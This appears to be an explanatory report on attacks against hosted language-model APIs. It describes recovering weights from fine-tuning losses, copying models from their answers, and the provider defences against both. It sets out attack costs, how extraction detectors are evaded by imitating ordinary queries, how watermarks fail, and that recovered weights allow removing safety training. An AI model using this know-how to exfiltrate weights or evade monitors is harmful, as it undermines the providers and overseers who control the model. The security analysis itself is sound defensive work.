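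Someone trying to recover weights would have more trouble with rounding. Measuring the same example again doesn't help, because the same loss always rounds to the same figure. The attacker could batch the example with many different sets of other examples, so that the rounding errors vary and partly cancel. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, so each additional decimal place takes about 100 times as many. If the attacker needed one more decimal place than the service reported, the earlier estimate of 7.8 years for an output layer would become 780 years. This is an untested calculation, and attackers would need less time if they accepted less accurate weights.

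Adding random noise has a similar effect, but customers can average it away more easily if the service draws new noise each time. If the typical error is 0.1, the average over 100 copies of an example is off by about 0.01. A provider could prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same text. Honest customers would then find it harder to choose between two training runs with nearly equal losses. In Khilar's toy model, noise hid the weights better than it hid the hidden dimension, although he added it to logits, not to training losses.

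In April 2025, Google set minimum learning rates and batch sizes, which reduce the number of losses that describe the base model. The minimums also give honest customers less freedom to train gently on small data sets. A provider could go further and withhold the first loss of each job, the only one that still comes from unchanged weights, but customers would then lose the starting point for judging their progress. Google has used its minimums on a live service, but Labunets and colleagues didn't repeat their measurements afterwards, so the case for these limits is based on reasoning about how training works.

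Job quotas limit the total number of values a customer can obtain. With a quota of ten jobs a day, the 16,800 jobs needed for a hidden dimension would take 4.6 years, and the 410,000 needed for an output layer would take 112 years. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish the first in 17 days and the second in 13 months. Most honest customers could work within such a quota, though a company comparing many settings might not. A quota would do little to stop smaller attacks. Labunets and colleagues used 90 jobs to improve one prompt injection, which would take nine days under this quota.

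Customer vetting makes extra accounts harder to get. Microsoft vets customers for GPT-5, and OpenAI's rule about recent use had a similar effect, though that may not have been its purpose. Vetting doesn't change what an approved customer can measure, and it shuts out honest newcomers. How well it works depends on how carefully a provider checks who its customers are, and laboratory tests of a model can't measure that.

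Providers can also monitor jobs and the resulting models. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) described continuous automated safety tests of fine-tuned models and checks on how customers used them. Both look for harmful behaviour, so a job with a tiny learning rate would probably pass, since the resulting model behaves just like the base model.

A monitor for weight leakage would need to look for other signs, such as many jobs that barely change the model, or files that pair the same prompt with thousands of different one-token answers. The output-layer attack requires such files. Honest customers rarely need to do either, so the main drawback for them would be some loss of privacy.

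### Copying a model from its answers

Functional copying needs only a model's ordinary answers, so none of these limits affect it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six copying methods under the same conditions. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open 70-billion-parameter model that the researchers treated as closed. The attacker sent 1,000 queries, saw only the text of the answers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them.

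| Attack | How it trains the copy | Average accuracy on six tests | Similarity to the target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | On the target's answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | On short answers taken from the target's text | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| LoRD | By comparing the target's answers with the copy's own | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| SODA | To prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
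| GAD | Against a second model that tries to tell their answers apart | 55.8% | 0.148 |
| QEDKS | On answers to templates and follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.349 |

The last column gives BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. The researchers rescaled it so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Model Leeching shows that a copy can solve as many problems as any other copy without answering like the target.

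The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for copying than they look. The small model could already follow instructions before the attack, and the comparison includes neither its original scores nor the target's, so it doesn't show how much the copies gained from the 1,000 answers. Raising the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 didn't help much. SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same, SODA's rose slightly, and that of Model Leeching and QEDKS fell.

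Other evidence suggests that copying is a practical concern. The *JudgeStealer* attack worked on closed models using only text, though only for the narrow task of grading answers. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) cite an Anthropic report of large copying campaigns that used many accounts and targeted reasoning, tool use and coding.

### Detecting and disrupting copying

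A provider might notice copying from the queries themselves. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, propose judging 1,500 queries at a time, because a single query often looks innocent. Their detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the incoming queries with past ones from ordinary users. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

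MMD² = average similarity among ordinary queries + average similarity among incoming queries − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

If the two groups are alike, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 0.4, which suggests that the incoming queries concentrate on something unusual. The detector raises an alarm when the result exceeds 95% of the results from comparing ordinary queries with each other, so the provider doesn't need examples of attacks.

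The researchers tested it on 14 combinations of attack and ordinary queries.

| Share of attack queries | Groups of queries that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

These are good results, but detection is harder for a large service. If the service handled 15 million queries a day, the detector would check 10,000 groups and raise about 30 false alarms. An attacker who sent 1,000 queries that day would account for less than 0.01% of the traffic, far below the 5% at which the detector missed two attacks in five. Checking each account separately would help only if the attacker didn't spread the queries over many accounts.

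The later benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested this detector. It recognized QEDKS, whose templates and follow-up questions form an unusual pattern, but largely missed SeqKD, which took its prompts from real conversations and standard test questions. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by asking questions like those of ordinary users.

The benchmark also covered defences that alter the model's answers or examine suspected copies, with Qwen models in place of the Llama models. Three of the methods change answers to make them worse training material. One of them, ADS, weakened QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD or SODA, and the most consistent method reduced performance only modestly. Three others hide a signal in the answers so that the provider can recognize a copy later, but the signal often failed to appear in the trained copy. However, trying to remove such a signal can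 make the copy less accurate. Translating one method's marked answers into French and back lowered the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

Diao and colleagues propose a defence against attackers with many accounts. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the provider can control this randomness. Under the proposed defence, an account's first question on a topic uses the same random numbers as every other account's first question on that topic, and later questions are matched in the same way. Each account still receives normal answers, but an attacker who combines answers from many accounts gets less variety.

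Their analysis covers a simplified case without prompts, in which an attacker has *K* accounts and sends *T* requests from each. The gap between the copy's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). With the defence, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*T*, so for 100 accounts the gap is ten times as large. In experiments with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target, the defence also made copies worse at mathematics and programming. The defence wouldn't protect training losses, because computing the probability of a given answer involves no random choice of words.

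### Weighing leakage against copying

For a competitor who wants a cheap substitute, leakage through training metrics matters much less than copying. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained each copy on 1,000 answers. A Gemini job with 1,000 examples returned 1,000 losses, but finding the hidden dimension alone would take about 16,800 such jobs. Even a complete output layer can't generate answers by itself, while a copy is a working model from the start. Copying also requires only inference from the provider, so it remains possible after the provider stops selling fine-tuning.

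Copying has less of an advantage over leakage for someone who wants to attack the model itself. A copy gives its own probabilities, which may differ from the target's in ways that matter for the attack. In the Gemini study, losses from one model helped much less in attacking other Gemini models than in attacking that same model. An attacker who developed prompt injections on a copy might similarly lose much of the advantage when using them on the target. The study didn't test copies trained to imitate the target, which might work better than these related models.

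Exact weights can also make copying more effective. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who has the output layer needs far fewer queries to collect complete sets of probabilities, which contain much more information for training a copy than the text of an answer. An attacker who recovered all the weights could remove the model's safety training, or use its gradients to design attacks and test them on an exact replica, none of which is possible with the output layer alone.

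The value of architectural facts is harder to judge. Knowing a model's hidden dimension helps a competitor estimate its size, and knowing the architecture would spare an attacker some guesswork in later attempts to recover weights. But Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* says it is unclear how much a leaked architecture matters, because architectural changes seem to account for a minority of the algorithmic progress since the transformer. Redwood Research also argues that AI companies can protect weights by having their own researchers use a hosted training API instead of accessing the model directly.
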